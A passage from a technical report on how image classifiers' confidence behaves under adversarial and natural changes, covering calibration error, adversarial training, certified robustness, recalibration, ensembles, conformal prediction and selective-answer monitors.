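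| Effect of the deliberate change | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Lowers the probability of the correct class | 47.2 | 11.6 |
| Lowers confidence in the predicted class | 25.2 | 13.5 |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 23.7 | 0.9 |
| Raises the probability of the correct class | 1.1 | 7.4 |

Each network has the same accuracy in all five rows. The worst result, 47.2 points, comes from a change that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. Someone who monitored only the ordinary network's accuracy would not notice that its confidence had become almost useless.

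Emde and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses a classifier's confidence to price credit. The classifier's predictions of who will default could all stay the same while its estimates of risk, and therefore the lender's prices, became wrong.

Obadinma and colleagues found large effects on traffic signs too. A ResNet-50 labelled 97% of the signs correctly before and after the changes, but its average confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.59. On CIFAR-100, average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.47 while accuracy stayed at 88%. They call changes of 5% of the pixel range small, but that is about 13/255, so the results at 2/255 are better evidence about changes people can't see.

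In theory, accuracy places almost no limit on the damage. Suppose a classifier with K classes has an accuracy of q. The ECE is largest when every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer has the lowest confidence a winning class can have, which is just above 1/K. The total is then

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

With 100 classes and an accuracy of 88%, this is 0.99. The strongest changes that Obadinma and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 reached 0.61. Larger models were not clearly more resistant, since the figures for three sizes of ResNet and two of vision transformer all lay between 0.53 and 0.62.

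Lowering confidence took less searching than raising it by a similar amount. Softmax helps explain why. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires the logit margin to fall by 0.8, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires the margin to rise by 2.4.

Temperature scaling did not help. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 with temperature scaling had an ECE of 3.4% on unaltered pictures and 64.3% on altered ones. A method that Obadinma and colleagues designed for this problem reduced the ECE on altered pictures to 21.8% by raising low confidences. This works when most answers are right, as they were here. On pictures with thick fog, the same correction could hide low confidence that was justified.

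Using a Bayesian classifier does not guarantee protection either. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small changes greatly shifted the uncertainty of a Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits and made it much worse at recognising unfamiliar images. Adding a detector is also not enough, because detectors tested only against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who know about them, as Kalita and Singh caution.

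### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to minimise the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that a small change can cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change of at most ε to each pixel value. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change, and the outer minimum makes the network better at withstanding it.

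In the example with 150,528 weights, the worst change of 1/255 always reduces the lead by 5.9. With a lead of 3, the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^−3) = 0.05, so ordinary training has little left to correct. The worst change lowers that lead to −2.9, which raises the loss to log(1 + e^2.9) = 2.96. Adversarial training can reduce this worst-case loss by increasing the lead or by making the weights smaller, so that the same change in the input reduces the lead by less. Scaling up all the weights equally would not help, because the lead and the reduction would grow in proportion.

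Finding the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it by searching for a damaging change to every picture at every training step. This takes a lot of computation. Asante and colleagues reduce it by searching only around the 20% to 30% of pictures in each batch whose logits change most under ordinary alterations. They report that accuracy on adversarial examples was as good as with full adversarial training, or better.

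Adversarial training has made networks much more robust, but they are still far from immune to attack. To study human judgement, Reznik and colleagues used four ImageNet classifiers that were among the strongest available. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the same 1,000 pictures before and after changes of up to 4/255 in pixel values, made by a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack.

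| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 28.8 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 25.0 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 18.7 points |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17.4 points |

Even the best classifier tested lost more than a fifth of its correct answers under attack. The true worst-case accuracy could be lower still, since an attack can miss damaging changes.

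Making a classifier more robust can also make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. In tests by Obadinma and colleagues, adversarial training reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 88% to 79% on CIFAR-100, but only from 97% to 96% on traffic signs.

The evidence that adversarial training makes confidence smoother is indirect, because it comes from studies that measured ECE but not slopes. In the ImageNet results of Emde and colleagues, changes of up to 2/255 moved the ECE by as much as 43 points for the ordinary network and by at most about 8 for the adversarially trained one. On traffic signs, the strongest changes that kept the label raised the ECE to 42% with ordinary training and 16% with adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore seems to make confidence change less for the same change in the picture, though on CIFAR-100 the adversarially trained network's ECE still reached 43%.

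Adversarial training improves calibration on unaltered pictures for some networks but not others. The ImageNet network had an ECE of 9.0 points with adversarial training and 3.7 without it. Raising the adversarially trained network's confidence in every prediction nearly removed the error, so it must have been underconfident. Three highly ranked robust networks for CIFAR-100 had ECEs of 14% to 19% on unaltered pictures. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an ECE of 3.5% on the same dataset, slightly better than the 5.2% of its ordinary counterpart. Emde and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Grabinski and colleagues that found robust models to be better calibrated.

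A network that resists changes meant to alter its label can also still be vulnerable to changes meant to alter its uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports this for an adversarially trained model, which performed poorly when the changes targeted the spread of its probabilities.

### Guarantees about the label

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a harmful change doesn't exist. A certificate does provide one, for every change up to a stated size. The guarantee from logit margins and slopes described earlier is one kind of certificate, but it is usually too cautious for large networks. Randomised smoothing, the method of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), avoids this problem by changing the classifier:

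1. Make many copies of the picture and add independent random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with an ordinary network.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

If someone alters the picture slightly, the noisy copies of the altered picture still look much like those of the original, so the vote can't change much. Let p₁ be the share of votes for the winning class and p₂ the share for the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every change shorter than

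R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. R is a length in the same Pythagorean sense as for logit changes, applied here to the pixel values. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, R is 0.41.

In practice, the shares are estimates from a limited number of copies. The 2019 experiments used 100,000 copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance of error in each certificate. The table shows how often the smoothed ResNet-50 was both right and certified on 500 sampled ImageNet pictures, using figures from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

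| Noise σ | No change | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 | R = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% |

More noise allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy. The zeros appear because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies leaves some doubt about p₁, which limits R to about 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Combining smoothing with adversarial training gave higher certified accuracy at every radius.

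The radii are smaller than they look. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 produces a change of length 1.52, so a certificate with R = 0.5 only covers changes up to a third as long. The changes of 4/255 in the AutoAttack tests can reach a length of 6.1, far larger than any radius in the table.

### Guarantees about confidence

Votes don't record confidence, so if 95% of the noisy copies go to the same class with a confidence of 0.51 each, the picture gets the same certificate as it would at 0.99. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that certified radius and confidence were barely related. Many ImageNet pictures had a large radius and low confidence.

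They therefore average the probabilities of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. If a class has an average probability of c, then after any change of length R or less it lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) + R/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. With c = 0.90 and σ = 0.25, the probability stays between 0.81 and 0.95 for changes up to 0.1, but only between 0.61 and 0.99 for changes up to 0.25.

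These limits rule out jumps over small distances. With σ = 0.25, the average probability can change by at most 1.6 per unit of distance, so an input change of length 0.01 moves it by at most 0.016. This holds however steep the underlying network is, because the averaging smooths it out.

The limits are cautious because they assume the worst arrangement of scores with the same average. An average of 0.55 could come from copies that nearly all score 0.55, or from some that score 1 and others that score 0. In the second case, a change of only 0.03 in the input could bring the average down to 0.50. Kumar and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees by also using the spread of the scores.

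A guarantee that confidence stays near 0.90 doesn't show that 0.90 was justified. Kumar and colleagues point out that their method guarantees nothing about calibration, so a smoothed classifier's confidence could be provably stable and still too high.

Emde and colleagues ask how large the ECE could become if every picture's confidence moved to the worst value its certificate allows. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10. The last column is for networks trained further on changes chosen to damage calibration.

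| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, best calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 47.1 |

For these small pictures, a radius of 0.20 is equivalent to changing every value by a little under 1/255. Even at that radius, the certificates do not rule out an ECE of about 28 points. The figures come from a numerical search that may miss the true maximum, so they are not strict guarantees. The extra training helped mainly at the larger radii, and on ImageNet its effect was only 1% to 2%.

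Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to avoid both smoothing and retraining. For each group of medical images with similar confidence, they add up the calibration error on unaltered images, an allowance for the limited sample, and the steepest slope of confidence in the group multiplied by the size of the permitted change. The total is meant to be an upper limit on the calibration error after any change of that size.

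With vision transformers on familiar data, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups, compared with less than half for simpler methods. But it was often loose, lying 30 to 50 percentage points from the measured error on average. It also held less often under distribution shift, for between 23% and 57% of the groups with a ResNet-18. The limit is not a strict guarantee, because the method measures the slope only at the original image, and the slope can be much steeper a short distance away.

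### What does the worst case imply for ordinary gradual change?

A certificate covers every change within its radius, including ordinary ones, but ordinary changes soon exceed that radius. If an object moves by one pixel and a typical pixel value changes by 0.02, the length of the change is 0.02 × 388 = 7.8. At that distance, the limits on a smoothed probability with σ = 0.25 are practically 0 and 1, so the probability could be almost anything. The certificate could cover a slight flicker in the sensor, but not a moving object or thickening fog.

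Even if a harmful change exists, it may never occur in a camera's images. Ordinary changes rarely align with a classifier's weights as closely as a deliberate one does, but they aren't random either, and they can build up over many steps. Suppose that 51% of the weights in the earlier example are negative and 49% are positive, and that the whole picture gets brighter by 1/255 at each step. This small imbalance lowers the lead by 0.12 per step, about eight times the typical effect of random noise. After 50 steps, the picture is brighter by a fifth of the full range and the lead has fallen by 5.9, which is as much as the deliberate change lowered it in one invisible step.

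Performance can be much better under ordinary corruption than in the worst case. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested an adversarially trained network on unaltered, corrupted and deliberately altered CIFAR-10 pictures. AUROC measures how well the network's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Pictures | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.1% | 0.87 |
| Corrupted | 76.1% | 0.85 |
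| Deliberately altered | 54.4% | 0.78 |

Corruption lowered the network's accuracy by 9 points but hardly affected the ranking of its answers. Deliberate changes lowered accuracy by 31 points and noticeably weakened the ranking. Someone who judged the network by its worst case would therefore underestimate how useful its scores are in bad weather. Results on corrupted pictures would make it look safer against an attacker than it is.

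The worst case is the relevant test for a lender whose customers might gain from misleading the classifier. With a roadside camera in fog, it is more useful to measure confidence and accuracy over the gradual changes the camera will see. Small deliberate changes can still help the camera's designers find where confidence changes sharply near ordinary pictures, and they can then check those places with real movement and weather.

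## Can recalibration or different training make confidence follow the input?

Adversarial training changes the whole network, which takes a lot of computation and can cost accuracy. Recalibration is cheaper because it keeps the trained network and only corrects its confidence afterwards. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

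p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.936. Dividing them by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.736. Engineers choose the T that minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, on labelled examples that weren't used to train the network.

### What one temperature cannot fix

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, called the temperature. This doesn't move the decision boundary, so a classifier that switches from duck to rabbit too early will still switch at the same point. Only the width of the dip in confidence around the switch changes. On the steep path with k = 60, a temperature of 1.5 has the same effect as lowering k to 40, so the stretch with confidence below 0.95 grows from about 10% of the path to 15%.

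Vector scaling can move the boundary because it gives each class its own multiplier and added constant. But *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can treat equivalent logits differently. Logits of 4, 1, 0 and of 14, 11, 10 produce identical probabilities. If vector scaling multiplies the second class's logit by 1.5, the first set becomes 4, 1.5, 0 and the first class still wins, but the second set becomes 14, 16.5, 10 and the second class wins. Flexible methods can also overfit a small set of held-out examples and make the classifier less accurate. Kirscher and colleagues note that if vector scaling must never change the winning class, it reduces to temperature scaling.

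A temperature fitted on clean images is right only while a given margin corresponds to the same accuracy. In the invented example below, a two-class classifier has a margin of 3 on every clear picture and 2 on every foggy one.

| Conditions | Accuracy | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 1.37 | Confidence, T = 4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Thick fog | 60% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

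A scaling temperature of 1.37 calibrates the classifier exactly in clear air but leaves it badly overconfident in fog. The temperature that calibrates it in fog makes it underconfident in clear air.

### A test on 420 classifiers

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested recalibration on eight datasets with real-world changes instead of artificial damage.

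| Dataset | Task | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 17 kinds of animal | Unfamiliar subtypes |
| Entity-30 | 30 broad categories | Unfamiliar subtypes |
| iCam | 182 wildlife categories | New locations, category frequencies |
| DomainNet | 345 kinds of object | From photographs to paintings, sketches and other styles |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides, 2 classes | Staining at other hospitals |
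| CXR | Chest X-rays, 2 classes | Scanners, patients, frequency of disease |
| RETINA | Eye disease, 5 grades | Equipment, patients, frequency of disease |
| EMBED | Breast density, 4 grades | Scanners |

They trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned others from large pretrained networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP. Besides ordinary cross-entropy, they tried four ways of discouraging overconfidence in training: label smoothing, which moves the target probabilities away from 0 and 1; entropy regularisation, which penalises concentrated probabilities; both together; and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. They combined these with ten recalibration methods and measured ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the probabilities and the correct answer, so with two classes a confidence of 0.9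 scores 0.02 if the answer is right and 1.62 if it is wrong.

For a single classifier, recalibrating with some irrelevant pictures was the most effective step. The researchers added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as an energy-based method designed for distribution shift, which also uses irrelevant pictures. After accounting for the textures, the researchers found no significant differences between the recalibration methods.

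With temperature scaling, the textures can help only by changing T. Suppose we add one texture image for every ten clear pictures in the fog example, and each texture image also has a margin of 3. The fitted temperature would rise from 1.37 to 1.63. Confidence in thick fog would fall from 0.81 to 0.77, which is closer to the accuracy of 60%, but confidence in clear air would also fall, from 0.90 to 0.86, although 90% of those answers are right. The study found this trade-off on several datasets, and Su and colleagues found it when they fitted a temperature to unfamiliar subtypes.

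Classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift with every recalibration method tested. The researchers also compared model sizes and attributed this to pretraining rather than to larger networks. Recalibration still helped these classifiers, and temperature scaling with textures gave the best average calibration over familiar and shifted data on six of the eight datasets.

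Specialised training methods helped mainly when the networks were not recalibrated afterwards. Without recalibration, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven datasets among the networks trained from scratch, and it halved the ECE of ordinary training on Living-17 and Entity-30. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar result on clean CIFAR-100 images. Training a ResNet-50 to minimise the Brier score reduced its ECE from 8.6 to 5.5 points, but after recalibration its ECE was 2.7, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50 that was also recalibrated.

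Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a pretrained network and recalibrating it using textures. For those who can use several networks, they recommend calibrating each one without textures and then averaging them. If recalibration is impossible, they suggest training with label smoothing and entropy regularisation together. This advice concerns average errors on separate groups of images, so a classifier built this way could still have confidence that jumps as one image changes.

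### A different temperature for each input

If a foggy picture needs a higher temperature than a clear one, an obvious remedy is to let the temperature depend on the picture. The method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose does this using the rank of the picture's confidence:

T(x) = a × (1 − q(x)) + b

Here q(x) is the share of answers in the clean calibration set whose confidence was no higher than that of x, and a and b are positive numbers fitted on the same set. With a = 2 and b = 1, an answer at the top of the clean ranking gets a temperature of 1, and one at the bottom gets 3. The predicted class stays the same, because all of a picture's logits are divided by the same temperature.

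The table compares this method with temperature scaling and isotonic regression on CIFAR-100-C, using the same ViT-B/16 whose ECE had tripled by grade 5. Isotonic regression maps the original confidence to a new value using a step function that never decreases. The researchers fitted all three methods on clean images.

| Grade | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, isotonic regression | ECE, rank-based temperature |
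|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 17.5 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 9.9 |

The rank-based method was best at every grade, although its ECE also quadrupled between clean images and grade 5. Temperature scaling was poor even on clean images, so part of the gap comes from errors in this network that a single temperature can't correct. Making the rank-based formula more flexible, with ten straight pieces instead of one, raised its ECE at grade 5 to 10.6.

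The method looks up each rank in a list of clean answers, so if damage lowers confidence on every picture, every rank falls and every temperature rises. This seems a more likely reason for the improvement than the one Chakraborty and colleagues give, which is that ranks are more stable than raw confidence when conditions change. It also implies that the method doesn't correct the error when a damaged picture keeps a very high confidence, because the picture then keeps a high rank and a low temperature.

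Other methods use information besides confidence. Density-aware calibration, which Roschewitz and colleagues also tested, sets the temperature partly by how far a picture's representation lies from those of the training images. It improved calibration substantially for mammograms and made little difference on many of the other datasets, but combining it with some recalibration methods worsened calibration for tissue slides.

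### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of networks trained separately for the same task. In this example, five networks, each with the steep slope of k = 60, switch class at t = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 along the path. The table compares their average original-class probability with that of the middle network alone.

| t | One network | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
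| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Averaging the five networks replaces the single network's large drop with five drops of about 0.2, and confidence is below 0.95 for 44% of the path instead of 10%. Averaging over networks makes the jumps smaller because the user receives the average, whereas averaging over pictures, as with the signs in fog, only hides them. The benefit depends on the networks switching at different points. If all five switched at t = 0.5, their average would be as steep as any one of them.

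An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the winning class. If one network gives "duck" 0.9 and another gives "rabbit" 0.9, the ensemble's confidence is about 0.5. This is useful if networks disagree more under unfamiliar conditions.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever recalibration method they used. This agrees with earlier results by Ovadia and colleagues on corrupted images. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked best on shifted data, while applying it after averaging gave a lower ECE on familiar data for five of the eight datasets. Adding textures, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse. A plausible reason is that averaging already lowers confidence and the textures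 then lower it too far.

### Softer labels in training

Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the correct class, which no finite logits can reach, so the loss always favours a larger margin. Label smoothing sets a target that the network can reach:

new label = (1 − λ) × old label + λ / K

With ten classes and λ = 0.05, the value Roschewitz and colleagues used, label smoothing sets a target of 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. A network that meets this target exactly has a logit margin of 5.3. Label smoothing therefore lowers the confidence at both ends of a path from one class to another. Confidence can still change abruptly in the middle, because the method sets no targets for images between the training examples.

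Mixup, the blending method that Collins and colleagues studied, does train the network on such images. If w is the first picture's share of the blend, the new training example is:

image = w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂

label = w × y₁ + (1 − w) × y₂

A network that fitted these labels perfectly would give the first class a probability of w, so that probability would fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 along the blend. But smooth confidence along a blend doesn't guarantee smooth confidence as an object rotates or disappears into fog, because those images don't look like blends. The blended labels may also be wrong, since Collins and colleagues found that people often see a 50/50 blend as mostly one of its two objects.

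Mixup, which trains a network on blended pictures, was not among the five training methods Roschewitz and colleagues tested, so their results can't show whether it helps calibration under real shifts. Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup made the network's internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more, which is a reason for caution.

### Does better calibration also improve ranking and smoothness?

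With two classes, confidence always rises with the logit margin, so a single temperature can't change which of two predictions has higher confidence. ECE may improve a lot, but the most confident half of the predictions will be the same ones as before. With more classes, the order can change. Logits of 4, 1, 1 give a confidence of 0.91 and logits of 4, 2, −6 give 0.88, but at T = 2 the first falls to 0.69 and the second only to 0.73. The new order isn't necessarily better, and Rabanser and Papernot saw little benefit from temperature scaling when choosing which predictions to accept.

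Information about the conditions can improve the ranking of answers by confidence. In the two-class fog example, suppose one foggy picture has a margin of 4 instead of the usual 2, so it outranks the clear pictures, which have a margin of 3. If a visibility sensor allowed the system to use T = 4.93 in fog and T = 1.37 in clear air, the foggy picture's confidence would be 0.69 and a clear picture's would be 0.90. The foggy pictures would stay in the same order among themselves, but they would rank below the clear ones, which the classifier gets right more often. An ensemble can also improve the ranking, because it uses the disagreement between networks, which a single network's confidence can't include.

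Better calibration can make confidence less smooth. Isotonic regression produces a step function, so a tiny change in the input can make the corrected confidence jump. The rank-based temperature can enlarge a small drop. Suppose 60% of clean answers have a confidence of at most 0.999 and 20% have at most 0.98, with two classes and with a = 2 and b = 1 as before. A fall from 0.999 to 0.98 then becomes a fall from 0.98 to 0.82. A fixed temperature of 1.8 would make it a fall from 0.98 to 0.90.

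A large change in confidence after a small change in the input may be justified if accuracy falls sharply at that point, but not if the object has only moved by a pixel. Recalibration uses only the network's outputs, so it can't reliably distinguish these cases. Anti-aliasing and distance-aware training instead change how far the network's internal representation moves when the input changes.

### Returning several labels

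Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one, also guarantees how often the set will contain the right label. This share is the coverage. For a coverage of at least 1 − α, the standard procedure is:

1. For each of n labelled calibration pictures, compute a score of 1 minus the probability given to the correct class.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
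3. For a new picture, list every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration pictures and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every class with probability at least 0.07. On the five-step path from duck to rabbit in the first table, the procedure would return "duck" at step 1, both animals at steps 2 to 4, which would show the user that those pictures are ambiguous, and "rabbit" at step 5.

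The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. But it requires the calibration pictures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 pictures is equally likely. The new picture's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This is an average over all pictures, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds. In *Predicted Class Correction*, a threshold meant to give 90% coverage on ImageNet covered one class of audio equipment only 65.8% of the time. Similarly, a threshold fitted on pictures from every fog level could cover nearly all the clear ones and far fewer of the foggy ones.

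### Coverage on damaged images

A clean calibration image and a new foggy image are not exchangeable, because fog tends to lower the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class and so raise that class's score. *Predicted Class Correction* measures this effect on ImageNet-C, using a threshold fitted on clean images and a target coverage of 0.90. The last row is calculated from the results for all 15 corruptions.

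| Corruption | Coverage, grade 3 | Empty sets, grade 3 | Coverage, grade 5 | Empty sets, grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.772 | 0.085 | 0.522 | 0.184 |
| Fog | 0.629 | 0.143 | 0.360 | 0.264 |
| Stretching | 0.706 | 0.112 | 0.264 | 0.164 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.509 | 0.201 | 0.096 | 0.545 |
| Contrast | 0.600 | 0.171 | 0.053 | 0.757 |
| Average of 15 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

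Under the strongest contrast change, most of the sets were empty, so a user would quickly see that something was wrong. Stretching is more dangerous because the sets still looked normal. Between grades 3 and 5, the average number of labels per set barely changed, from 1.36 to 1.42, while coverage fell from 0.706 to 0.264. At grade 5, about two-thirds of the non-empty sets did not include the right label.

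### What it costs to restore coverage

Refitting the threshold on pictures from the new conditions would restore the guarantee, but those pictures usually have no labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) starts by using the classifier's own answers as labels. This makes the threshold too strict, because the classifier's answer always has the best score. Apart from ties, each prediction set then contains at most one label, so coverage can't exceed accuracy.

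They prove that the coverage of this simple version is at least

1 − α − loss − L × ρ

where the loss is measured on the original data, L limits how fast the margin can change with the input, and ρ is the average distance that the images have moved. With a target of 80%, a loss of 0.1, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the guarantee is only 50%.

Their improved version keeps the classifier's answers where it is fairly certain and replaces the others with labels drawn at random. Random labels usually have worse scores, which loosens the threshold and enlarges the sets. The researchers choose the cutoff for "fairly certain" using labelled data from the original conditions. They prove that coverage is never lower than with the simple version, but not that it reaches the target.

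The table gives coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets, for images with altered appearance and added noise. The target coverage was 80%, lower than the 90% in the ImageNet-C test. The last column gives the results for a threshold fitted with the true labels.

| Images and noise level | Original threshold | Improved version | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 75.9% (0.91) | 90.1% (1.46) | 80.2% (1.02) |
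| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% (0.86) | 90.9% (3.84) | 79.8% (2.34) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% (0.83) | 78.4% (4.84) | 80.0% (5.06) |
| Digits, 2.0 | 23.9% (0.41) | 52.5% (2.27) | 80.3% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% (4.52) | 93.1% (15.23) | 79.6% (5.76) |

At the middle noise level on CIFAR-10, the improved version raised coverage from 51.5% to 90.9%, but the average prediction set grew from about one label to nearly four. Coverage exceeded the target there and on CIFAR-100, where the sets were almost three times as large as necessary. On the noisiest digits, coverage was far below the target.

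The method also needs a batch of pictures from the new conditions and assumes that each class is as common as before. As fog thickened, an operator would have to keep collecting pictures and refitting the threshold, and each threshold would fit conditions that had already passed. Better thresholds also can't recover detail that the classifier no longer detects. At the highest noise level on CIFAR-10, even thresholds set using the true labels reached 80% coverage only with sets that listed about half of the ten classes.

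## Can a monitor use confidence to notice that a classifier is getting worse?

An operator can refit a temperature or a threshold only after noticing that conditions have changed. A monitor that watches a classifier in use can withhold individual answers that are too doubtful to act on, or raise an alarm when accuracy over the whole stream has fallen. Confidence may be good enough for one of these jobs but not the other.

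### Withholding a doubtful answer

A system that withholds low-confidence answers makes fewer errors but leaves more work for people. The share of answers it accepts is its coverage, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is its risk. (In conformal prediction, coverage means how often a set of predicted labels includes the right one.) To draw a risk-coverage curve, a tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts them one by one, and records the risk after each one. If a classifier gives ten answers and the ones ranked 6th, 8th and 10th are wrong, its risk is 0% at 50% coverage and 30% at 100% coverage.

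| Answers accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 30% |

A perfect ranking would put the three errors last, so the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage. With a random ranking, the risk would be about 30% at every coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all coverages, so a lower AURC is better.

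The curve describes only the conditions in which the tester measured it. The invented road-sign classifier from the start of this report gave half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.3 at every fog level. With a threshold of 0.5, its coverage would always be 50%, but its risk would rise from 0% in clear air to 6%, 10% and then 24% in thick fog. People would receive the same number of withheld pictures every day, so they couldn't notice the problem from their workload.

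Risk can also stay steady while coverage falls, which is much safer. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that accepts a classifier's labels only where it estimates that their error rate will be below a target. With a target of 5%, the error rate among accepted labels was 5.0% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. As the researchers brightened the pictures further, the method accepted fewer of the correct labels, but the error rate changed little. Brightness is one of the milder corruptions, so this result may not hold for heavy noise or fog.

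### Does it help to check whether an answer survives small changes?

A classifier's confidence comes from a single version of the picture, but a monitor could also alter the picture slightly and check whether the classifier's answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh call this idea the Decision Consistency Framework. They tested it with the same six mild changes they used for their certificate, such as rotating the picture by 2 degrees or making it 10% brighter.

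The consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of the six changes that don't change the label, and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If the label stays the same under five of the six changes and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.87.

They compared this score with ordinary confidence in 201 evaluations on everyday photographs and retinal scans. The table shows the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on undamaged pictures. "Frozen" networks are pretrained networks in which only a new final layer was trained.

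| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen varied networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five final layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 |

Confidence did better than the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute, because it needs seven passes through the network. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, where a second check would be most valuable, the share of unchanged labels had an AUROC of 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

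The flip inequality explains this result. A label changes only if the logits move far enough to close the margin. Since the original output already contains the margin, consistency can add information only if the logits of wrong answers move further than those of right answers with the same margin. Kalita and Singh compared answers with similar margins and found almost no difference (AUROC 0.515).

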